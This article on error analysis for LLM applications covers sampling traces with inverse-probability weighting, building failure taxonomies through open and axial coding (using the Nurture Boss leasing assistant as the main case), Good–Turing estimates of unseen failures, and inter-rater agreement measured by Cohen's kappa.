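Users' complaints can reveal faults that a classifier misses, because users know what they wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints from real chats in which users corrected or questioned an answer. They asked two models to revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model addressed the complaint 89% of the time when it saw it and 70% of the time when it didn't. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint succeeded, an LLM judge preferred that revision to the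 other one only 34% of the time.

That 34% is uncertain because the automatic check used to decide which revisions had succeeded agreed only weakly with human annotators on real chats. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, which used answers with planted errors. In that experiment, the judge preferred the larger model's successful revision 55% of the time, so it would still miss many faults that a user could point out.

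Some complaints don't point to a defect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort users' remarks, and it labeled only 48% as applying to anyone asking the same question. In their example of a remark that would not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

Few people leave feedback. In Google's coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports much more feedback on a public chatbot, with ratings from 31% of users, in 19% of conversations and on about 5% of the chatbot's messages. Crowdworkers judged a sample of the unrated messages and considered 17.5% of them not good. Only 2.2% of all the chatbot's messages got a thumbs-down, so there were more than seven unrated bad messages for each thumbs-down.

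Whether feedback leans towards praise or complaint depends on how the team collects it. The public chatbot got slightly more thumbs-up than thumbs-down, but what users write leans towards complaint. *WildFeedback* (2024) looked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. It found them in 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Anthropic calls user feedback "sparse and self-selected" and says it skews towards severe problems.

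Reading only complaints may also skew the sample towards skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used LLMs to label about 21,000 WildChat conversations for the user's skill with AI and for failures. Failures appeared in 24% of the least skilled users' conversations and 64% of the most skilled users', who attempted harder tasks. The least skilled users gave a clear sign of the problem in 12% of their failures, compared with 59% for the most skilled. Multiplying these figures gives a visible failure in about 3% of the least skilled users' conversations and 38% of the most skilled users'. A team that read only complaints would therefore see the most skilled users' problems about 13 times as often, although their failures were less than three times as common. Part of this gap comes from the definition of skill, which counts pushing back on the AI's answers as skilled.

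### Random traces and honest counts

Husain and Shankar recommend keeping some random traces in every batch so that the team might find failures its current signals don't cover. Otherwise, a team could fix problems until its classifier flags nothing and never learn about the failures it misses. A team that reads a targeted sample also needs random unflagged traces to estimate how common a failure is overall.

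Suppose a classifier flags 500 of the shop's 10,000 traces. The team reads 100 of the flagged traces and 100 of the others, picking at random within each group:

| Group | Traces | Read | Failures found | Failure rate | Estimated failures in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 150 |
| Others | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 32 | 3.4% (weighted) | 340 |

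Pooling the two groups gives 32 failures in 200 traces, or 16%. That is nearly five times too high, because half of the reading came from a group that makes up only 5% of the traffic. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the traffic: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%. In general,

estimated prevalence = Σ (Nₕ/N) × (fₕ/nₕ)

where N is the total number of traces, Nₕ is the number in group h, nₕ is the number the team read from that group, and fₕ is the number of failures it found there. Each trace must belong to exactly one group. Equivalently, each trace the team reads stands for Nₕ/nₕ traces, which is 5 for a flagged trace and 95 for any other. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Mohl and colleagues used it for their scanners, aiming to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark and then weighting the results.

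More than half of the estimated failures in the table, 190 of 340, are in unflagged traces. The estimate of 190 comes from only two failures in a sample of 100. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 0.5% to 7%, so the real number of unflagged failures could be anywhere from about 50 to 670. One more failure in the unflagged sample would raise the overall estimate from 3.4% to 4.35%, while one more in the flagged sample would raise it only to 3.45%.

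This split is slightly worse than 200 random traces for measuring prevalence alone, and reading about 30 flagged traces and 170 others would be better than either. But the even split found 32 failures, while 200 random traces would contain only about 7, so the even split is far more useful to a team trying to understand what goes wrong.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the same distortion with real numbers. The agent failed its task in 37 of the 100 random conversations but in 70 of the 100 long ones. A team that read only the long ones and used the raw count would have reported a failure rate nearly twice that of the random sample.

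### Letting earlier labels choose the next traces

Active learning is a machine learning technique in which a person labels some examples and software uses those labels to choose which examples the person should label next. It is usually used to train a classifier with less labelling. Shankar adapted the idea in 2026 to look for failure modes, and *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) offers it as part of a set of written instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code.

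With ai-evals-course's *error-discovery* (2026), an agent first studies the traces and builds a page where a person can review them. It then clusters the traces on several features and picks varied examples for the reviewer to start with. The reviewer's notes are saved in annotations.json, which a command watches for changes. When a new note arrives, the agent updates its draft of the failure taxonomy and looks for traces that are similar or that fail differently. According to Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026), the agent also checks earlier records for each new pattern.

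Suppose the shop's reviewer writes, "told her it was cancelled, tool had returned an error". The agent can search the remaining traces for other confirmations that follow an error and suggest five of them. If 9% of traces contain a false confirmation, the reviewer would need to read about 55 random traces to find five. The reviewer still accepts or rejects each suggestion. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar also tell reviewers to annotate at least 30 traces before they see any suggestions, because the agent's early guesses could bias their judgement.

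Active learning does not always beat random selection, even for training classifiers, the task it was designed for. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four active-learning strategies with random selection for training classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. With labels from two of the LLMs it used, only one strategy beat random selection with any regularity, by about two percentage points at most, and another did worse than random selection every time. This doesn't test Shankar's workflow, because finding new kinds of failure is a different task from training a classifier. Husain and Shankar's walkthrough demonstrates the workflow but doesn't compare it with reading randomly chosen interactions.

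The weighting formula can't correct counts from traces chosen this way, because nobody knows how likely the agent was to pick each one. The same applies to the pool of roughly 100 "diverse" traces that Husain and Shankar recommend starting from. They advise counting the failures in each category at the end, but those counts describe the pool, where the share of each failure may differ greatly from what users experience. To estimate prevalence, the team needs to draw a new random sample once it has a list of failure modes.

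### Messages, conversations or users

The team also has to decide whether to sample messages, conversations or users. Suppose 900 of the shop's customers have one conversation each and 100 frequent customers have nine each, so that each group accounts for 900 conversations. The assistant fails in 2% of the first group's conversations and 10% of the second's. A random sample of conversations will give a failure rate of about 6%. If the team instead picks customers at random and takes one conversation from each, the rate will be about 2.8%. The 6% figure is better for estimating how many conversations fail, and the 2.8% figure is better for describing a typical customer's experience.

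Single messages lack context, and even a whole conversation can be too small a unit. If a customer comes back the next day because her refund hasn't arrived, each conversation may look fine by itself, and only someone who reads both will see the problem.

Several traces from one user also tell a team less than the same number from different users. The user's account, habits and way of writing stay the same, so the assistant tends to fail repeatedly or not at all. If the team reads m traces from each user, the effective sample size is roughly

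n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of traces and ρ is the correlation between results from the same user, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five traces from each of 20 users and a correlation of 0.3, 100 traces carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. Nam and colleagues sampled 372 developers, who produced about 36,000 turns. Their stated margin of error of 5 percentage points suits claims about the share of developers, but the turns are not 36,000 independent observations.

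A single source can dominate even a random sample. Potts and Sudhof estimate that WildChat contains more than 200,000 conversations that apparently came from someone running an automated character in a gaming chat group. In their sample, these conversations all date from April to July 2025 and make up 1,654 of the roughly 4,000 conversations from those months (about 41%). They created a sharp apparent rise in unskilled users. Potts and Sudhof left them out of most of their analysis, but note that a product's developers would want to know about them.

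### What the logs leave out

Users often don't comment on failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an LLM label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these failures and a clear sign in 12%, with the rest mixed. The 79% is partly due to short conversations, since in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message and so never had a chance to object in the chat. Among longer conversations, the user gave no sign of a problem in 50% of failures.

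Potts and Sudhof also had four recent models answer 2,000 of the one-message requests. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and they report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no users saw the new answers, so the result is weak evidence about how often people notice newer models' mistakes.

A careful reader can find some of these failures in a random sample. Others leave no evidence in the trace. For example, the tool may report a cancellation as successful when the warehouse never received it. To find such failures, the team has to compare the traces with the shop's order records.

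The logs also stop recording people once they leave. Nam and colleagues found that developers who sounded unhappier were slightly less likely to use the assistant again in the following weeks (correlation 0.15). They included only people who had made more than 10 requests, a cut-off based on median use, so the study excluded anyone who tried the assistant twice and gave up. If customers whose requests fail stop using the shop's assistant, its failure rate may drop the next month even though the team hasn't fixed anything.

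Conversation logs also lack the requests that people never make. A customer who assumes the assistant can't change a delivery address will phone the shop instead. In Potts and Sudhof's study of AI fluency, the least skilled users' tasks averaged 1.5 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 3.1 for the most skilled. The least skilled users may have wanted only simple things, or they may not have known what else to ask for, and a team can't tell which from their conversations. It can learn more from phone calls to the shop and interviews with former users.

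### How often to read

Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, which in their experience usually lasts two to four weeks. Between cycles, they recommend reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly outliers such as very long conversations, sessions with several retries and traces that automatic monitoring has flagged. New systems need a full analysis every week until their failures settle into a pattern, while mature ones may need it only monthly. Husain and Shankar also advise a new round after a major change, an incident or a surge in complaints. Anthropic likewise recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. This is advice from practitioners, and neither source compares schedules.

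The weekly outliers can alert a team to a new problem but can't show whether failures are becoming more common overall. Even the larger batches measure that only roughly. If the shop's team finds false confirmations in 9 of 100 random traces one month and 4 of 100 the next, the drop could easily be chance.

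## How do notes on single interactions become a list of failure modes?

Forty separate notes on 100 conversations are hard to act on. To decide what to repair, a team needs a failure taxonomy, a short list of the application's failure modes with a definition for each. The best-documented example comes from Nurture Boss, whose assistant answers prospective tenants and residents for apartment managers by text message, email, voice and web chat. The company let Husain and Shankar use anonymised conversations for teaching, so several published walkthroughs cover the same material.

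### Four conversations and their notes

In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain goes through some of these traces and writes a note on each. Vo (2025) describes another trace in *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows*. The table condenses four of these traces and paraphrases the notes.

| What happened | Note |
|---|---|
| Someone texts to ask for a one-bedroom apartment with the bathroom not connected to the bedroom. The assistant lists three apartments without regard to the bathroom, in formatting meant for a web page. When the customer brings up the bathroom again, the assistant promises to check and does nothing. | Said it would check on bathrooms but didn't. Did not follow instructions. Web formatting in a text message. |
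| A customer wants a one-bedroom with a study. None is listed, so she asks the assistant to tell her when one becomes available. It replies that it has no specific information. | Should have handed off to a human or made more effort to keep the customer interested. |
| A customer moving from California asks for a virtual tour tomorrow. The assistant books a tour for today. When the customer objects, it calls the booking tool again, which leaves two bookings. The property offers tours only in person. | We don't do virtual tours. We don't do rescheduling. |
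| A customer writes, "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant answers as if the question were about special offers. | Unclear what the user wanted. Should have asked. |

This reading and note-taking is called open coding. Husain can do it in about 30 seconds per trace because he already knows the system prompt and skips it. Strick van Linschoten (2025), who took Husain and Shankar's course, gives a similar pace of about an hour for 100 traces in *Error analysis to find failure modes*.

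A reviewer working at that speed misses things. In his notes on the tour, Husain doesn't mention that the day was wrong, even though that mistake made the customer ask for a change. He tells reviewers not to worry about catching everything, which is reasonable as long as they later recheck the traces against a list of failure modes.

### What belongs in a note

A note should describe what went wrong for the customer and leave the cause for later. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course*, describes a tool that returns the wrong information to a voice assistant. The software may have misheard the caller, or the database may contain an error. A reviewer could spend an afternoon on such guesses without reading another trace. Kortix's *error analysis*, a copy of instructions Husain published for coding agents, contrasts "SQL missed the budget constraint" with a guess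 that the model didn't understand the budget. SQL is the language of database queries, so anyone can check the first note by looking at the query.

Because of a wrong guess about the cause, a note can also end up in the wrong group. Vo reports that one of Nurture Boss's failures occurred because the system prompt did not include the current date. Without it, even an excellent model could not work out what "tomorrow" meant, but someone who saw the assistant book the wrong day might write "model is bad at dates".

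Notes also need enough detail to make sense without the trace. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, suggest that a new employee should be able to understand each note, and say that reviewers often write too little. "Did not follow instructions" in the table is too vague because it omits which instruction was missed. "Ignored the request for a separate bathroom" would supply that detail and takes only a few seconds longer to write.

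Their advice on good traces varies. In the same guide, they ask the reviewer to mark every trace as a pass or a fail and to explain the passes too, including anything that could have been better. In the interview, Husain skips traces in which nothing is wrong. Skipping is faster and probably better for a first round. Explained passes become useful later, when the team has to show an LLM judge the difference between a pass and a fail.

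*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends that beginners record the first failure in the trace when one mistake leads to others. The wrong tour date led to an objection and then a second booking, and a separate note for each could make one fault look like several. Kortix adds that the later symptoms disappear once the team fixes the original cause.

That is only partly true of the tour, because even with the right date the assistant could not move a booking, so the next customer to change her mind would end up with two bookings. The virtual tour that did not exist was a separate problem. Recording only first failures therefore saves time but undercounts failures that tend to happen late in a conversation. If 10 conversations contain a double booking and 4 of those began with a wrong date, a tally of first failures will include only 6 double bookings.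 Husain and Shankar allow reviewers to note all the independent failures if they have time, and Husain did so for the tour.

Reviewers should also write down problems that the model did not cause. *AI Evals* describes a support assistant that tells a customer an order has shipped but doesn't include a tracking link. The reviewer should record the missing link even if the assistant has no way to fetch one. Otherwise the reviewer would have to work out what caused each problem before deciding whether to record it, and the team wanted to postpone that diagnosis. Leaving these problems out would also hide some of the easiest fixes. For example, if the assistant books a second tour because it has no tool for rescheduling the first, a programmer can add the tool.

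Finally, the reviewer starts without a rubric, a detailed set of criteria for judging answers. In another example from *AI Evals*, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. Someone checking it against the policy would find nothing wrong. The team might not realise how frustrating the process is for customers until they have read several of these conversations. Reading outputs changes what reviewers want from them, which is known as criteria drift. Kortix does, however, let the agent suggest common types of problem, such as invented facts or the wrong tone, if a reviewer senses something is wrong but can't put it into words.

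### From notes to failure modes

In axial coding, the reviewer groups similar notes and gives each group a name and a one-sentence definition. This begins once there are enough notes to compare. Kortix puts that point at 30 to 50 traces and advises against waiting for all 100, because early groups help the reviewer notice similar problems in the remaining traces.

In the interview, Husain asked Claude to write a first draft of the failure modes from his notes. Its suggestions included "capability limitations", "misrepresentation" and "temporal contextual awareness". He found some of them too broad to act on. Shankar suggested testing a category by imagining someone else using it to label traces. She said that even she would not know what to do with "temporal issues".

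The next table applies her test to the leasing assistant. "Poor quality" and the definitions in the second column are illustrations.

| Too vague | Specific enough to use | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | Missed handoff to a human: the customer asks for a person or needs one, and the assistant carries on alone | State in the prompt when to transfer |
| Temporal issues | Books a tour for a different day from the one requested | Put today's date in the prompt |
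| Misrepresentation | Offers a service that the property doesn't have | List the available services |
| Capability limitations | Books a second tour instead of moving the first | Add a tool for moving bookings |

The phrase "needs one" is still open to interpretation. When Husain later turned handoff failures into an automatic check, he expanded the definition to cover seven situations, including ignored requests for a person, sensitive matters such as billing disputes, and same-day tour requests. He also described cases that did not count as failures. A first definition can be much shorter, but it should let a reviewer answer yes or no for any trace.

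Two groups should become one if they describe the same problem in different words. *AI Evals* gives the example of two notes on a property assistant, "wrong tone for investor" and "too casual for luxury buyer", which both describe a mismatch between the assistant's tone and the type of client. "App crashes after login" and "login takes too long" both mention login but need different fixes, so they should stay separate. Kortix also separates invented facts about a property, such as solar panels, from invented actions by a client, such as a tour request the client never made.

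Kortix splits such notes on the grounds that they have different root causes. This is in tension with the advice to leave causes alone, and a team that follows it literally will be guessing at causes again. In these examples, however, no diagnosis is needed, because the trace shows whether the assistant made up a feature or a request. As a compromise, a team can split groups when the visible behaviour differs and would probably need different repairs, then revise the split if an investigation later shows otherwise.

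Husain and Shankar recommend fewer than 10 main failure modes, and Kortix suggests 5 to 10. A short list is easier to use, but the limit can encourage broad categories. The most common failure mode at Nurture Boss was "conversation flow issues", which covered both missing context and awkward responses. Shankar preferred that name to "temporal issues" but thought it could be more specific, and Husain says he likes to break it into subcategories. With subcategories, the main list stays short and the developer still has specific problems to fix.

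Some notes won't fit any category. Husain had a model assign his notes to categories and regretted not giving it a "none of the above" option. Without one, the model had to put every note in an existing category, which hid any missing category. In a lesson of the course, Bakshi noticed that ChatGPT's first set of categories omitted the assistant's failure to call a tool. Such gaps are common, so the instructors recommend applying proposed categories to the notes by hand.

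### Why old traces need new labels

Every change to the list makes some earlier labels out of date. Suppose the reviewer first notices a double booking in trace 51 and finds three of them in traces 51 to 100. If nobody rechecks the first 50, the tally will be 3 in 100, although the rate was 6% in the traces checked for them. A later rise or fall in the rate could then be due only to when the team thought of the category.

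The reviewer should also go back to traces that have no notes. Husain's spreadsheet had one row for each note, so a conversation he had marked as passing could not enter any category. Kortix describes a table with a row for each trace and a yes-or-no column for each failure mode, and tells the reviewer to go through all the traces again. With a column for "books the wrong day", the reviewer could record the mistake in the tour conversation that the original notes left out. This second review would also correct the undercount from recording only first failures.

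Kortix expects two or three rounds of merging, splitting and relabelling. Labelling 100 traces for eight failure modes takes 800 yes-or-no decisions each round, so it helps to settle the definitions on a smaller batch first.

### The count, and what Nurture Boss gained

Once the labels are stable, counting is simple. Husain used a spreadsheet's pivot table, which counts the rows in each category and lets the user click a count to see the conversations it includes. He found about 40 errors in 100 traces. The tally below is invented, but it uses the same totals and resembles the published results.

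| Failure mode | Failures in 100 traces | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't clarify an unclear message | 10 | 25% |
| Missed handoff to a human | 8 | 20% |
| Books a second tour instead of moving the first | 7 | 17.5% |
| Offers a service the property doesn't have | 4 | 10% |
| Web formatting in a text message | 3 | 7.5% |
| Promises to check something and doesn't | 2 | 5% |
| Six other kinds, seen once each | 6 | 15% |

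Husain reports that conversation flow, handoffs to humans, and rescheduling accounted for more than 60% of all problems at Nurture Boss. If that share applies to the batch of 100 conversations with about 40 errors, these three issues produced roughly 25 of the errors. The team needed several weeks to make the fixes the analysis suggested.

The case's best-known result is about how the assistant handled dates. Husain writes that it failed 66% of the time when users said things like "two weeks from now", and that its success rate rose from 33% to 95% after the team sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for them and worked to improve the results. These figures cover only requests that involve dates, so they don't measure the assistant's overall performance.

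Husain doesn't give the number of test cases. If the 95% was 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval would run from 76% to 99%. Even the bottom of that range is far above 33%, so chance probably doesn't explain the improvement. It is less certain that customers saw the same gain, because the team built the tests from failures it had already found, and Husain doesn't mention any test cases kept out of the repair work. He also doesn't say how much of the gain came from adding the current date to the prompt, a repair that a team might have found after reading a single bad booking.

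The published accounts also divide the failures differently. Husain's field guide describes rescheduling problems as trouble with dates, whereas Vo describes failures in which a request to reschedule a tour created another tour. Fixing one may take a line in the prompt, and fixing the other may take a new tool. If the team counts both as "rescheduling", it can't tell how much each fix would help.

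A category's rank also depends on how broad it is. In the invented tally, unclear messages rank first with 10 failures. If the team split them into misread abbreviations (4), messages sent in several pieces (3) and vague requests (3), missed handoffs would rank first, even though the assistant's behaviour would be the same. Before arguing over a ranking, a team should check that the categories are about equally broad, or compare the repairs instead.

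### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar tell reviewers to keep reading traces until new ones no longer reveal new failure modes or change existing ones, a point called theoretical saturation. Their rule of thumb for reaching it is a pool of about 100 diverse traces, with at least the first 30 read unaided. Kortix tells reviewers to stop once they have read about 100 traces and found no new kind of failure in the last 20.

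Strick van Linschoten reports that Husain called 100 traces a magic number to get people started, and Bakshi takes it mainly as a warning that 10 or 15 won't be enough. No calculation supports the number. A simple application may need fewer, and one that serves several kinds of customer may need many more.

A team can estimate how much it is still missing with a formula that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

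chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of failures recorded so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. In the tally, 6 of the 40 failures are the only ones of their kind, so about 6/40, or 15%, of further failures will be of a kind that isn't on the list.

Six of the 40 failures are each the only one of their kind, so a failure picked at random has a 6 in 40 chance of being unlike the other 39. If the reviewer had found one of those six last, it would have been a new kind of failure at that point. The next failure has nearly the same chance of being new, because it follows 40 failures instead of 39.

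The estimate also shows that 20 traces in a row without a new kind of failure are weak evidence that the list is complete. If 40 of every 100 traces contain a failure and 15% of failures are of unknown kinds, each further trace has about a 6% chance of revealing a new kind. The chance that 20 traces in a row reveal none is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%, so the reviewer could easily meet Kortix's stopping rule while 15% of failures were still of unknown kinds. If the number of kinds seen only once stayed at six, the team would need 120 failures, or about 300 traces, to bring the estimate down to 5%.

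The 15% is rough because it comes from only 40 failures. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 28%. The formula also assumes a random sample of traces, but the recommended pool is chosen for variety, which tends to produce more one-off failures than ordinary traffic would. Asking an agent to find more examples of each new failure has the opposite effect, because a kind of failure with a second example no longer counts as a one-off. A team that wants a usable estimate should calculate it from random traces only.

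The result depends on the categories too. If the reviewer groups the six one-off failures under "other quality issues", N₁ falls to zero and the list looks complete, although nobody has learned anything new. Very narrow categories raise N₁ and make the list look incomplete, because almost every failure becomes the only one in its category.

### Can anyone show saturation?

Qualitative researchers have argued for years over what saturation means. In *Saturation in qualitative research*, Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) found that the term's meaning is uncertain and that researchers use it inconsistently. They distinguish four approaches, which differ partly in whether saturation concerns data collection, analysis or theory development. A 2024 work with the same main title reports that, because of this lack of clarity, researchers often don't explain how they determined that they had reached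 saturation.

A reviewer may have stopped finding new failure modes but still be changing the definition of a missed handoff with every batch. That reviewer hasn't reached saturation by Husain and Shankar's definition, which includes changes to existing failure modes. Kortix's count of traces without new failure modes would miss these changes.

Some researchers have tried to make saturation measurable. *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data* (2020) defines it as the point when the set of themes that have come up in interviews equals the set of all relevant themes. This definition is clear, but it doesn't provide a test, because researchers would already need to know all the relevant themes to apply it.

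Another approach is to look back after the analysis. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (2020) describes how Guest and colleagues calculated what share of all the themes found in the sample had appeared by a given point, and looked for the point where this reached 80% or 90%. This can show how early the known themes appeared, but it can't detect a theme that never came up, and the researcher has to finish the analysis before finding out whether it could have ended sooner.

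*A simple method* also lists reliance on probability theory or random sampling as a limitation of existing measures. Interview studies often choose their participants deliberately, so formulas like Good–Turing don't fit them well. The formulas suit product teams better, since they can usually draw conversations at random from their logs. Even then, a team can show at most that unseen kinds of failure probably make up a small share of all failures, not that its list is complete. Later customers may also bring problems that didn't exist when the team stopped reading.

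Most teams don't need a complete list of failure modes before they start fixing them. Three failure modes in the tally account for 25 of the 40 failures, which is enough work for several weeks. Reading another 200 traces first would mainly add rare problems to the list. The time would be better spent fixing the common ones and then reading a new sample, unless some of the rare problems could do serious harm.

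### Which failure to repair first

Kortix advises starting with the most frequent category but adds that a rare failure that loses revenue may matter more than a frequent one that is merely annoying. In the interview, Husain and Shankar apply the same reasoning to Nurture Boss. Conversation flow problems were more common than missed handoffs, but a product manager who considered a missed handoff catastrophic could reasonably put it first.

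The expected harm from a failure mode is its prevalence multiplied by the harm from one occurrence. Suppose that in one of the six one-off failures in the tally, the assistant told a parent that the building doesn't accept children. US fair-housing law generally forbids landlords to turn families away, so a single conversation could lead to a legal complaint. The most common failure, not clarifying an unclear message, occurs 10 times as often, so the remark about children deserves priority if one case does more than 10 times as much harm. The team can judge that it probably does without estimating the harm exactly.

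A pivot table sorted by frequency puts this failure at the bottom, and a summary might group it under "other". The count is also a poor estimate of how rare the failure is. One case in 100 random traces gives a Wilson interval of about 0.2% to 5.4%, so an assistant with 10,000 conversations a month could be making such remarks about 20 to 540 times a month.

To decide what to repair first, the team can separate failures that should block a release from those it can tolerate, then start with the serious group and use the counts to set the order within each group. *AI Evals* suggests this grouping for a related problem, combining the results of several evals, and discourages complicated weighted scores. If the team instead ranked each failure by multiplying its count by a severity score from 1 to 10, a product manager could change the order simply by raising a 6 to an 8.

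How easy a failure is to fix can reasonably matter more than how common or harmful it is. Web formatting in text messages affects only 3 conversations in 100 and does little harm, but if one sentence in the prompt fixes it, there is no reason to leave it until last. Kortix first considers whether a failure has an obvious fix, and then whether it deserves an automatic check.

A sample of 100 random traces can easily miss a rare problem, so some serious failures will have a count of zero. The team can list unacceptable outcomes, such as discrimination or disclosing another tenant's details, and search the full logs for signs of them. Such a list could grow without limit, so *AI Evals* recommends deliberately attacking the application to trigger a hypothetical failure at least once before building an eval for it.

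## Who decides what counts as a failure, and do the judges agree?

Every count in a failure taxonomy depends on someone deciding which traces contain a failure, and people often decide differently. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that her headphones arrived broken, and it replies with a link to the returns form. One reviewer may pass the reply because it is correct, while another may fail it because the assistant could have started the return itself. Husain and Shankar would let one person settle such cases, but researchers who measure quality usually want several people to judge the same material independently, to see how much the result depends on the judge.

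### One expert with the last word

*AI Evals* recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", to set the quality standard. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a legal product. Colleagues can give their views, but the expert decides. This saves time and money and avoids long arguments over single conversations. Husain and Shankar suspect that a product's scope is too broad if its team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction.

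If only one expert reads the traces, nobody may notice her blind spots. For example, if the shop's expert has run its returns desk for ten years, she may consistently but wrongly pass answers full of abbreviations that no customer understands.

Agreeing on what counts as a failure is harder when users come from several cultures. *AI Evals* allows for several reviewers at multinational companies, and advises that someone who knows the users' language and culture should set the standard for them. A translation can show what an answer means without showing whether its tone is appropriate. A shop that sells in Germany and Japan could give one person the final decision in each market. A majority vote would work less well, because three German reviewers could outvote the only colleague who can tell that a reply is rude in Japanese.

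### Several independent reviewers

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe an elaborate version of the other approach. It comes from Forum AI, a company that sells expert evaluation. Senior experts explain how they judge sample outputs, and a small group turns the explanations into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards independently. When their labels differ, a senior expert settles the case, and the team checks whether the same standard keeps causing disagreements, which often means its wording is ambiguous. Some disagreements persist because experts have different views, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". They refer these cases to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree.

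Husain and Shankar describe a similar procedure for teams with several reviewers. The reviewers label the same examples separately, discuss which part of the rubric caused each difference, add a rule or an example, and relabel. An expert settles any remaining disagreements and records the reason. In both approaches one person makes the final decision, and they differ mainly in whether other people judge the traces first.

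Having experts label the same cases independently shows how often they disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI system's medical answers met stated criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones.

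Few of the physicians were consistently strict or lenient, and which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels. A team that has one expert and wants an overall failure rate would therefore probably have gotten a similar figure from another expert. Individual labels are less reliable, because two physicians with the same overall pass rate can still disagree about many answers. The physicians also worked from written criteria, and reviewers who start without any may differ more.

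Neither the physician nor the criterion explains 81.8% of the variance, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to the individual case. This figure includes real differences in quality between the answers, so they are too pessimistic in treating it as a kind of noise in the physicians' judgement.

The main drawback of a second reviewer is the extra reading time. If the shop's team has time for 200 readings, one person can read 200 traces, or two people can each read the same 100. Reading 100 random traces instead of 200 raises the chance of missing a failure that affects 1% of conversations from 13% to 37%. For finding failures, more traces usually help more than second opinions.

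Having multiple raters matters more when comparing two systems. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that ignoring differences between raters makes results look more statistically significant than they are, and that collecting more ratings per item can be an efficient remedy. The study used data on toxic and unsafe text, on which people disagree a lot. A product team can compromise by having a second person label a random part of the sample without seeing the first person's labels.

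### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the shop's reviewers label the same 100 traces separately:

| | Second reviewer fails it | Second reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer fails it | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First reviewer passes it | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 90 of the 100 traces, but they could agree on most of them by chance. If each judge failed 15% of the traces at random, then on average both would fail 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of them and both would pass 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so they would agree on 74.5%.

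Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. With 100 traces the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.38 to 0.84.

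Both reviewers would report a failure rate of 15%, although they agree on only 10 of the 20 traces that at least one of them marked as a failure. A team that compared only the totals would miss the disagreement.

Kappa can drop sharply when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 traces. Both pass 90, and each fails a different five of the remaining 10. They agree on 90% of the traces, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is −0.05. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports near-zero and negative kappas between LLM judges and people, mostly for violations that rarely occurred.

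Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for deliberately lopsided test sets and reports raw agreement and two alternatives. One alternative, PABAK, equals 2Pₒ − 1 for pass/fail labels, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains. PABAK is 0.80 in both of the shop examples, even though the reviewers agree on 10 failures in the first and none in the second. The negative kappa in the second example does reflect this lack of agreement on failures. A team should look at the four counts in the table as well as any summary number. For a rare failure, it can also add suspected cases to the batch so that the reviewers have more failures to judge, though the kappa will then describe that batch and not ordinary traffic.

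Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two reviewers, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and graded scales. Goldfarb and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 between two experts who judged the neutrality of AI systems' answers about news.

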